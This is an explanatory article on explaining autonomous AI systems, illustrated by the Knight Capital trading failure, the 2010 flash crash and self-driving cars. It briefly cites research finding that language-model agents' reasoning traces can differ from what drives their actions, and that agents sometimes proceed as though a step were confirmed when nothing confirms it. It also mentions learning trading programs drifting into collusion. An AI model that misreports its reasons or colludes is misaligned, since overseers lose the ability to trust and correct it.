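# Explanations for AI systems that act on their own: trading algorithms and self-driving vehicles

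## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain what an AI system did and why in terms people can understand. For most of its history, the field dealt with systems that produce predictions or advice, such as a diagnosis for a doctor or a risk score for a judge, and leave a person to decide what to do. But a trading algorithm sends orders to a stock exchange, and a self-driving car brakes and steers, without waiting for anyone to agree.

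Explanation is still useful when an AI system acts on its own, but it has to serve different people at different times. A doctor advised by an AI system wants reasons before she treats the patient, while people who want reasons from a trading firm or a robotaxi company are mostly asking about something that has already happened, or about whether the system should run again tomorrow.

### From input to action

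A trading algorithm starts from a market data feed, a stream of messages that report the latest prices and the buy and sell orders waiting at an exchange. From these the program calculates a figure to guide its trading, such as a forecast of the price a second or a day ahead, or how much of a client's large order remains to be bought. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation, and it may be written by a programmer or learned from data. The algorithm's policy uses the figure to decide whether to buy, sell or wait, how many shares to trade, and at what price. Software then checks the order against limits on its size and on the firm's total exposure. If the order passes, a program called an order router selects an exchange and sends it there. The exchange matches the order with another one or holds it until a match arrives, and the algorithm updates its record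 of what the firm owns. The fastest firms go from price to order in well under a thousandth of a second, so their staff see totals on a screen but never see an individual order before it goes out.

A self-driving car runs through a comparable loop, which *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes as a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. Software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a model of the surroundings that lists each object, its type, its speed and where it will probably go next. A planner then compares possible trajectories (series of future positions for the car), and a controller converts the chosen one into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The loop repeats many times a second. An error in an early step can affect the later ones. If the software mistakes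 a bicycle for a parked car, for example, it will predict the wrong path for it. In some newer designs, a single neural network handles most of the steps from camera image to trajectory, which leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect.

### Can a person refuse the output?

An AI system's output is a recommendation if a person can refuse it before it takes effect, and an action output if no one can. The person who can accept, change or refuse a recommendation is the human intermediary.

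Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise by half a per cent in the next hour. On a trader's screen, the forecast is a recommendation to the trader, who may know that the company reports its earnings at noon and ignore it. If the firm connects the same model to an order router, every forecast above some threshold becomes a purchase. The model is as likely to be wrong as before, but the trader who knew about the earnings no longer reviews the forecast first. Nobody would read an explanation printed next to it until the firm already owned the shares.

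A driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under supervision is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety regulator, summarizes the arrangement as "you drive, you monitor", yet the driver does not approve each movement of the wheel. When the car brakes, the driver can respond by pressing the accelerator, but only after the braking has begun, so the braking command is a supervised action output. If the same car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, that proposal is a recommendation. The test therefore applies to each output separately, since one car can produce both kinds.

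A robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab, is a clear case of a system that acts instead of advising. NHTSA describes a car that drives itself within a limited area as "system drives, you ride". The rider doesn't accept or reject each driving decision, as a person receiving advice would.

This line between advising and acting differs from the one usually drawn in debates about self-driving. The engineering body SAE International grades cars from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (no human input anywhere). In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2019) places the turning point between levels 2 and 3, where the main duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. That is a sensible place to draw the line when deciding who pays after a crash, but it is too late for explanation, because at level 2 the car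 already does things that its driver did not choose and may well want explained.

An older scale, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, fits better. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) reprints the levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, though he thinks they have misled designers into believing that more automation must mean less human control. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program decides to. Level 6 is therefore the last at which the person can refuse. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so Sheridan and Verplank were already treating the report after the act as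 part of the design.

At level 6, the system acts unless the user vetoes the action within a set time. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of explanations in automated vehicles, groups this level with those at which a system acts only once the user approves. But silence is not approval, and half a second is too short for anyone to use a veto. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that people can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A user needs the same four things to veto an action.

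Many people who nominally approve an AI system's outputs lack the time or the grounds to reject them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price collect evidence of reviewers who rubber-stamp, defer too readily to the machine, and lose their own skills through disuse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly concludes that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should stop making scapegoats of the humans. When a reviewer has two seconds per item and no grounds for refusing, the system is effectively making the decision, even if its output is called a recommendation.

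### DARPA's two tasks

A person still has a decision to make when an AI system acts instead of advising. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes this decision as whether to rely on the automation, rather than whether to comply with a decision it proposes.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built its explainable AI programme around the same contrast between advising and acting. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing given to prospective bidders that August, presented the plan with two kinds of test problem. In one, "data analytics", an intelligence analyst searches a large amount of video and other material for items of interest. The system recommends candidates, such as two trucks being loaded, with an explanation of why or why not. The analyst then decides which ones to report or pursue.

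In the "autonomy" task, an operator sends autonomous systems on a series of simulated missions. A drone, for example, learns its policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward for good results) and flies the mission without anyone approving its choices. The operator gets the explanation in an after-action review and uses it to decide which tasks to delegate next time.

An analyst deciding whether to act on an item the system has flagged needs a reason for it now, and can check that reason against the footage. A drone operator reviewing a finished mission cannot call it back, but the review can still give the operator a sense of how the drone will behave on a future one. Evaluators therefore planned to test whether users could predict what the system would do and how to intervene, as well as asking whether its explanations were clear. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial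 Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes experiments in which users would work with full explanations, partial ones or none, and also with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. Of the eleven teams that built systems, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both, so even in this program advice got more attention than action.

DARPA's plan applies only partly to cars and markets, for two reasons. Gunning asked bidders to explain high-level decisions and leave out low-level motor control. That suits an operator who picks missions, but an investigator who wants to know why a car braked late may need an explanation of the motor control. The plan also assumes that the user is the system's own analyst or operator. It leaves out the pedestrian in front of the car and the investor on the other end of a mistaken order.

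### What the human intermediary did

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in the loop, from correcting errors to preserving jobs. For trading and driving, three functions matter most: the person caught errors, supplied context and carried responsibility.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and, if it got no answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any official being involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases an official had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of review, and 44 per cent is still very high. But the gap suggests that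 even poor review prevents many mistakes.

A person may know context that the system lacks. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds will set the estimate aside. Similarly, someone in a trading room who remembers that a price feed has been faulty all morning will set aside a recommendation that relies on it.

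When an AI system only advises, the person who acts on its advice can be questioned, disciplined or sued, and can give reasons for the decision. But if that person never understood the grounds for the advice, those reasons are a rationalisation. The person may also be blamed for the system's failures. The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact, which benefits the people who designed and sold the system. When the system acts on its own, there is at least no intermediary to use as a scapegoat.

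When an AI system acts instead of advising, no intermediary checks each output, so much of the error-catching has to happen when people approve the system before it runs. Shneiderman points to airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which leave no time for human control and therefore need careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The people who approve such a system are approving a whole policy rather than one output at a time, so they need to know how it behaves across many situations. They also have to supply the context in advance, for instance by deciding on which roads and in what weather a car may drive, because nobody will supply what they missed once the system is running.

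When an AI system acts instead of advising, some of the human's work shifts to monitoring it as it acts. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls this human-on-the-loop, meaning that the system normally runs by itself and a person can correct or override what it has done. The person monitoring needs very little explanation, mainly a sign that something is wrong and a kill switch, which stops the system without anyone first having to find out why it is misbehaving. Chesterman notes that people with their hands off the wheel are unlikely to stay attentive for long, as the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash illustrated, and that several carmakers planned to skip level 3 automation for this reason. A market regulator could instead turn a trading system's actions back into recommendations by requiring human approval for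 each trade, an option that Crootof, Kaminski and Price mention. The purpose would be to slow trading down enough to remove the advantage of high-speed trading.

After the system acts, investigators reconstruct the event from the log, the time-stamped record of inputs, internal states and commands. Engineers change the system's policy, and people who lost something ask for compensation. Shneiderman observes that market managers with adequate logs of trades can often repair the damage, whereas life-critical systems such as self-driving cars may do things that nobody can reverse. An exchange can cancel a trade, but after a fatal crash an explanation can only establish fault and prevent another crash.

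### Kinds of explanation

Different readers need different kinds of explanation. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard at night on a road that looks empty, and the driver behind runs into it and is injured. The injured driver wants a single-action explanation, which covers what the sensors registered, how the software classified it, and which command followed. A regulator who must decide whether the fleet may keep operating needs a policy explanation, which describes how the car behaves across situations, for example how often it brakes for objects that turn out not to be there. The regulator cannot get that from one crash, however well it is understood.

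Even thorough knowledge of the policy may not explain a single action. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps by calling on outside tools, on tasks such as airline customer service. Attribution methods, which score each input by its influence on the output, worked consistently on an ordinary one-shot classifier. On the agents, they showed which kinds of behaviour tended to accompany failure overall, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Checking each run's log against a list of behavioural rules could show this. One fault, an agent losing track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. An AI judge did the checking and the link is a correlation, so the figure is more useful for deciding where to look than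 for establishing causes.

A contrastive explanation says why the system did one thing rather than a named alternative, such as why a car braked instead of changing lanes. "Why not something else?" is second on DARPA's list of user questions, and Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the natural question for an agent is why it took this action at that moment, given the alternatives available. A firm can answer that question well only if the log records which alternatives the planner considered. A counterfactual explanation is similar, but names the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, a traveller might learn that arriving fifteen minutes earlier would have meant catching the train. Companies with trade secrets will like this kind of explanation because it need not disclose how the system works inside, but investigators may not like it for the same reason.

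People also use "why" to ask for either a cause or a justification, and the two are easy to confuse. A causal account of the braking might be that the software mistook a reflection for a stopped vehicle. A justification might be that braking is the safer choice whenever an obstacle is uncertain. The justification could be sound even if it played no part in what the car did, and a true causal account could reveal a serious fault. In one older type of program, the cause and the justification are close to the same thing. Sado and colleagues describe agents that store explicit beliefs and goals and choose actions by reasoning over them, so a statement such as "it turned left because it believed the road ahead was closed" can be read directly from the log. A neural network usually keeps no explicit list of beliefs and goals, so a statement like that about a network is someone's interpretation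 of what it did.

A good explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action rather than merely sounding plausible. Faithfulness is a particular concern with reasoning traces, the text a model writes before or alongside an action that reads as its reasons for acting. Chaduvula and colleagues consider these traces necessary but insufficient, because what a model writes can differ from what drives its behaviour. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool result and change of state that followed, and displaying any discrepancy.

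Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn this kind of check into a procedure. They split the user's goal into separate requirements. For each step in the log, they record whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, whether the agent's own notes support that, and whether any output from an outside tool supports it. These three yes-or-no entries can combine in eight ways, four of which count as mismatches. One example is an agent going ahead as though a booking were confirmed when nothing in the log confirms it. Human and automated judges found the resulting explanations more faithful to the log than those a language model wrote when simply told to explain it. The method does not test whether the agent's final answer was right, and it cannot identify causes that the log never recorded.

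### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to state what any explainable system owes its users. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a system's output broadly enough to include an action taken, and give the navigation of an automated car as an example. Their principles are these:

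- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

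For a system that acts, the principles Phillips and colleagues propose differ greatly in difficulty, though their paper does not rank them this way. The explanation principle is the easiest to meet because it only requires the system to contain evidence, which a good log provides. Making explanations meaningful takes more work because a passenger, a safety engineer and a court share little vocabulary, but a company can write a separate account for each from the same log.

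Explanation accuracy is much harder. It differs from decision accuracy because a system can do the right thing while the explanation for it is false. DARPA's analyst had a chance to notice a false reason before acting on it, but the explanation for a system's own action usually comes after the outcome is known. By then a plausible explanation is easy to write, and the company writing it may be worried about a lawsuit. The only protection is to compare the explanation with the log, but a log of inputs and commands is not enough to establish what happened inside a neural network.

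The knowledge limits principle may be even harder to meet. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds, which can meet the principle by replying that the picture is too blurred. A car at motorway speed can't simply decline to answer, because stopping in the lane is itself an action, and a dangerous one. A trading program that stops sending orders may still hold shares it bought a second earlier, whose price keeps changing.

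## Two trading failures: Knight Capital in 2012 and the flash crash of 2010

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because a program that sent its orders to exchanges kept trading after it had filled them. Knight's engineers could not explain the fault soon enough to help that morning. Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, US share prices had collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Investigators traced the start of the fall to a selling algorithm that had done what its owner set it to do. The algorithm was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but that explanation did not account for what happened to the market.

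### Old code on the eighth server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated Knight's failure. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The code sat in Knight's order router, SMARS, which received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's systems and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders to fill each one. A customer's order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders for 100 shares each. The router had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares as child orders were filled and stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005, two years after Knight stopped using Power Peg,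 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg and left it on the servers, where an order could still activate it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code, so reusing it was safe only if the old code was gone. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

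On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions (completed trades), roughly 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies and would have to buy them back.

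In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

In hindsight the explanation is complete. It is also contrastive, since it shows why the eighth server misbehaved and the other seven did not. The fault, as the SEC describes it, involved no machine learning, only ordinary code that programmers could read. That did not help Knight much that morning, because its engineers first had to find the code responsible.

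### What Knight's staff could see

Knight's systems produced a correct clue to the fault before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal program began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff in response to customers' orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them that morning. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

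The SEC thought that the e-mails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the problem in time. They did, but that is easier to see now than it was then. The e-mails were accurate, but the people who received them had no reason to think they mattered. Even an engineer who opened one might not have been alarmed to read that a function retired nine years earlier was disabled.

After the market opened, senior staff could see that something was wrong. Large positions were building up in the 33 Account, an internal account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled customer order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. Their monitor, PMON, displayed positions but not their limits, so staff had to know already that the 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions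 eventually exceeded 3,000 times that amount. PMON sent no automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

### Stopping the router and explaining it

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders carrying the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

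The SEC does not report why the team did this, but undoing the latest change is a normal first step when software goes wrong. Presumably they believed the new code was at fault. That explanation was reasonable but false, and acting on it did more harm than having no explanation would have done.

Switching the router off would have required much less knowledge. Suppose a customer orders Q shares, and the router has traded E of them and has child orders outstanding for another O. Then E + O should never exceed Q. A program can check this sum before each child order goes out without any information about flags, servers or code from 2003. If the sum is too large, the router is trading shares that no customer ordered, which is always an error, so the program can halt it at once, before anyone has diagnosed the cause.

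The SEC said Knight lacked this control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the eventual loss was about $10 million a minute, a rough estimate of what it cost Knight to look for the cause before stopping the router.

One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar safeguard, so a person had to decide whether to switch it off. The router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Switching it off would have left many customers with unfilled orders, and an employee who did not yet know what was wrong might well have hesitated to do that. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning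 system from the market. If a firm sets the conditions for a halt in advance, its staff do not have to justify one under pressure.

A halt doesn't undo completed trades, and Knight still had billions of dollars of positions to get rid of. It also doesn't make the router safe to use again. Someone needs the full explanation, including what happened on the eighth server, before deciding to switch the router back on.

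### The Market Access Rule

The law already required Knight to have controls of this kind. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The rule ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers' orders go straight to the exchange with no checks.

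The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains the rule with an example that now looks prescient. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Because people cannot react fast enough to stop this, the rule requires the broker to apply its controls before an order reaches the market.

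The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, too much is sent in a short time, or they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these safeguards directly, with narrow exceptions, and keep a written description of them. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

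None of these duties requires a firm to explain why its algorithm chose a particular trade. The written description covers only the controls around the algorithm. This focus on controls seems to reflect what works for preventing a failure like Knight's, since a limit on duplicate orders stops a broken router even if no one understands the router.

Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router. One control capped the price of child orders, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 orders were of that kind. When Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm against the rule, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

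In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight correctly identified the cause and changed that system so that the error could not easily happen again. It did not consider whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders, though the incident had given it reason to. A correct explanation of a single action can encourage this kind of narrow repair because it directs attention to the one thing that went wrong.

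The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the Market Access Rule when it announced the settlement. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### A simple rule in a falling market

Output checks catch only orders that break a limit someone has thought to set. In the flash crash of 2010, the algorithm at the centre of the official account sold the amount its owner wanted at the pace its owner had chosen.

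It traded the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors buy and sell E-minis to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. The SEC regulates stocks and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, so staff from both agencies investigated together.

They described in their final report how a mutual fund company set out at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company used an algorithm set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

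If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next, and if 30,000 did, it would try to sell 2,700. Traders commonly sell large holdings this way because they expect a busy market to absorb more. That expectation is wrong when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

According to the final report, high-frequency trading firms, which use fast algorithms and usually hold a position only briefly, first bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them. With few other buyers, they traded increasingly with one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheap futures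 and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The safeguard responded only to price movements, so nobody at the exchange had to diagnose the fall or know about the mutual fund company.

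The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms' programs pulled out of the market altogether, and prices fell further. It is sensible for one firm to protect its money by stopping trading when prices look strange, but when many firms do it at once, hardly anyone is left to buy. So a kill switch that would have saved Knight in 2012 could make a crash worse if a whole market used it in the same minute. The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

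### Disputes over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staffs released preliminary findings on the flash crash on 18 May 2010 and final ones on 30 September, nearly five months after the event, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The two agencies' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) calls reconstructing a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking" because the data came in different formats and collecting it was not fully automated.

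The regulators also became more definite about the E-mini's part in the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, a trade press report on the preliminary findings, they said at first only that activity in one market may have led the others, though they had already identified one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. By September, the staffs' account of the crash placed the large futures sale near the beginning.

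Waddell & Reed had already objected in May to being singled out, saying it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said after the final report that the sale had made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it was under way, and that more than half of it had gone through while prices were recovering. The latter figure fits the staffs' account, in which the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the E-mini reached its lowest point.

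In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, heavy trading and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon, but he also wrote that the markets went into shock when the large sale began. Both can be true, because the sale may have set off a crash that it could not have caused on a calmer day.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, though the final report of 2010 had not mentioned him. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. Economists who later studied the full record of E-mini orders thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They found the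 data more consistent with the official account of a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market.

The argument is hard to settle completely because nobody can rerun that afternoon without the sale or without Sarao. Several things happened together and affected one another, so the timing of each is weak evidence about what it caused.

### What one algorithm's explanation can tell a regulator

It is easy to give a faithful explanation of any single action the selling algorithm took. For example, it sold 2,700 contracts in a given minute because traders had exchanged 30,000 in the minute before. But a list of such explanations for every minute of the sale would not explain why the market fell.

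A contrastive explanation is more useful. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale of similar size by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 the sale took about 20 minutes because the chosen rule had nothing to slow the selling as prices fell. From this comparison, the company can see what to change, and a regulator has grounds to ask whether such a rule should ever run without a price limit.

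An explanation of one algorithm can also help establish wrongdoing. If a trader's program places large orders and is set to cancel them before anyone can accept, that policy is good evidence that the trader meant to mislead. A court can convict on that basis without deciding how much the orders moved the market, which is much harder to determine.

The effect of the 9 per cent rule is harder to predict because it depends on everyone else's algorithms. The rule is harmless when patient investors make up most of the volume but dangerous when fast traders do, and you can't tell from the rule which kind of market it will run in. Even if every firm faithfully explained its policy, a regulator would still have to work out how the policies would interact. The same difficulty arises when trading programs that learn drift into collusion. In practice, firms guard their strategies closely, so regulators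 have mostly tried to collect a record of what every firm did.

### The consolidated audit trail

In July 2012, two weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted Rule 613. It required the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory bodies to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders across the US stock and options markets. The database was meant to give regulators timely access to comprehensive trading data, an aim the SEC restated in March 2026. After another crash, investigators would not have to start by gathering incompatible records from each firm.

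The database has been expensive and unpopular. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, puts the yearly cost at over $248 million, against an original estimate of $55.8 million. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the plan for funding it, but put the decision on hold while the SEC carried out an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Critics also worried that the database held investors' personal details, which the SEC has since stopped collecting.

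On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the database itself. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the plan would save more than $100 million a year and that Congress would fund the system. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

Under either arrangement, the audit trail records what firms did in the market but not what happened inside their algorithms. A future investigator could use it to see that a broker had sent thousands of orders for a customer who wanted a few hundred shares, but would still need the firm's own logs and code to find that the cause was a flag and a forgotten server.

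The audit trail covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not include the E-mini sale of 2010. Investigators would have to combine the audit trail with futures records from elsewhere to follow a crash from one market to the other.

Investigators who want to know which firm reacted to which also need accurate clocks. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC's proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard. If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's ran 50 milliseconds slow, both would comply, but their records would differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for Knight's router to complete about 150 trades.

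## Explaining a trading strategy that a machine has learned

The programs behind Knight's loss and the flash crash followed rules that people had written, so an investigator who found the right code could see why they sent each order. Other trading programs learn their rules by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward that engineers specify. The learned strategy may be a table with thousands of entries or a large neural network. Training sets the numbers in it, so nobody at the firm had a reason for choosing any one of them.

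### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers call a program that learns in this way an agent. At each step it observes a state, which for a trader might include recent prices, the orders waiting at the exchange and the shares it already owns. It then takes an action, such as buying, holding or selling. It receives a reward, perhaps its profit since the last step minus trading costs, and moves to a new state. Its policy links each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training aims to find the policy that earns the most total reward, even if some steps lose money.

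Many agents choose the action with the highest Q-value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones. If buying has a Q-value of 12 and holding has one of 5, the agent buys.

An agent has to estimate these values from experience. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the rule for Q-learning, a standard method. Suppose the agent's estimate for buying in some state is 10. It buys, receives a reward of 3, and reaches a state where the best action has a Q-value of 20. If rewards one step later count for 95 per cent as much, this experience suggests a value of 3 + 0.95 × 20 = 22. One experience may be unrepresentative, so the agent moves its estimate only part of the way towards 22. If it moves a tenth of the way, the estimate rises from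 10 to 11.2.

The agent updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so if it stops trying an action, that action's estimate stays the same even if it is wrong. The agent must therefore sometimes explore, which means trying actions at random, including ones that look poor.

### Why a trade is harder to explain than a forecast

An explanation of a price forecast can be limited to the inputs that produced it. A trading agent chooses trades for their consequences, so explaining a trade may also require describing what the agent predicts will happen later. For example, an agent that holds too many shares in one company might sell some even though it predicts the price will rise, because a fall would be very costly.

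A trade also changes the states that come next, because the agent then owns a different number of shares, has paid a fee, and may have moved the price. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023), a study of agents that hedge financial risk, describes a learned "inertia" in which the agent left its holding alone unless it had a strong enough reason to change it, which saved on transaction costs. Someone who looked only at market data could not explain this inaction, because it depended on what the agent already held.

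*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. In the paper's example, a driverless vehicle turns right at a junction because a road sign points that way, although the road to the left is just as short. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the journey. Similarly, a signal might determine whether a trading agent buys now or in five minutes without affecting its profit. If a risk manager asks why the agent lost money, a correct explanation of each purchase may not answer the question, because the loss is an outcome.

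### Distilling a policy into a simple rule

One way to explain a complicated policy is to train a simple one to imitate it, a method called policy distillation. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) did this in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* for an agent that traded a single financial instrument using data from a limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders.

The agent's state included the time, prices and trading volumes. At each step it could go long (buy one unit), stay flat or go short (sell one unit it did not own). Its reward was its profit or loss from the next price change. For example, if it went short and the price fell from €101 to €100, it gained €1. The agent estimated its Q-values with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many decision trees.

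The simple policy was linear. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results to get a score for each action, and converted the scores into probabilities. A person can read the weights, but a policy this simple cannot copy everything the original does, so the training has to determine which mistakes matter most.

Prices barely move most of the time, so it usually hardly matters whether the agent is long or short, but at a few moments they move a lot. Ordinary imitation treats a mistake that costs one cent the same as one that costs €5. Dispoto and colleagues' method, EXPLAIN, also imitates the original agent's choices, but it gives extra weight to actions with a high advantage. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value the agent can expect in that state from its usual policy. In a pole-balancing test, this gave better and steadier results than imitation alone. In a second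 test, driving a car out of a valley, imitation was already good enough.

For trading, the policy that came out was close to a single rule:

- Go long if the quantity waiting at the best buying price is larger than the quantity waiting at the best selling price.
- Go short if it is smaller.

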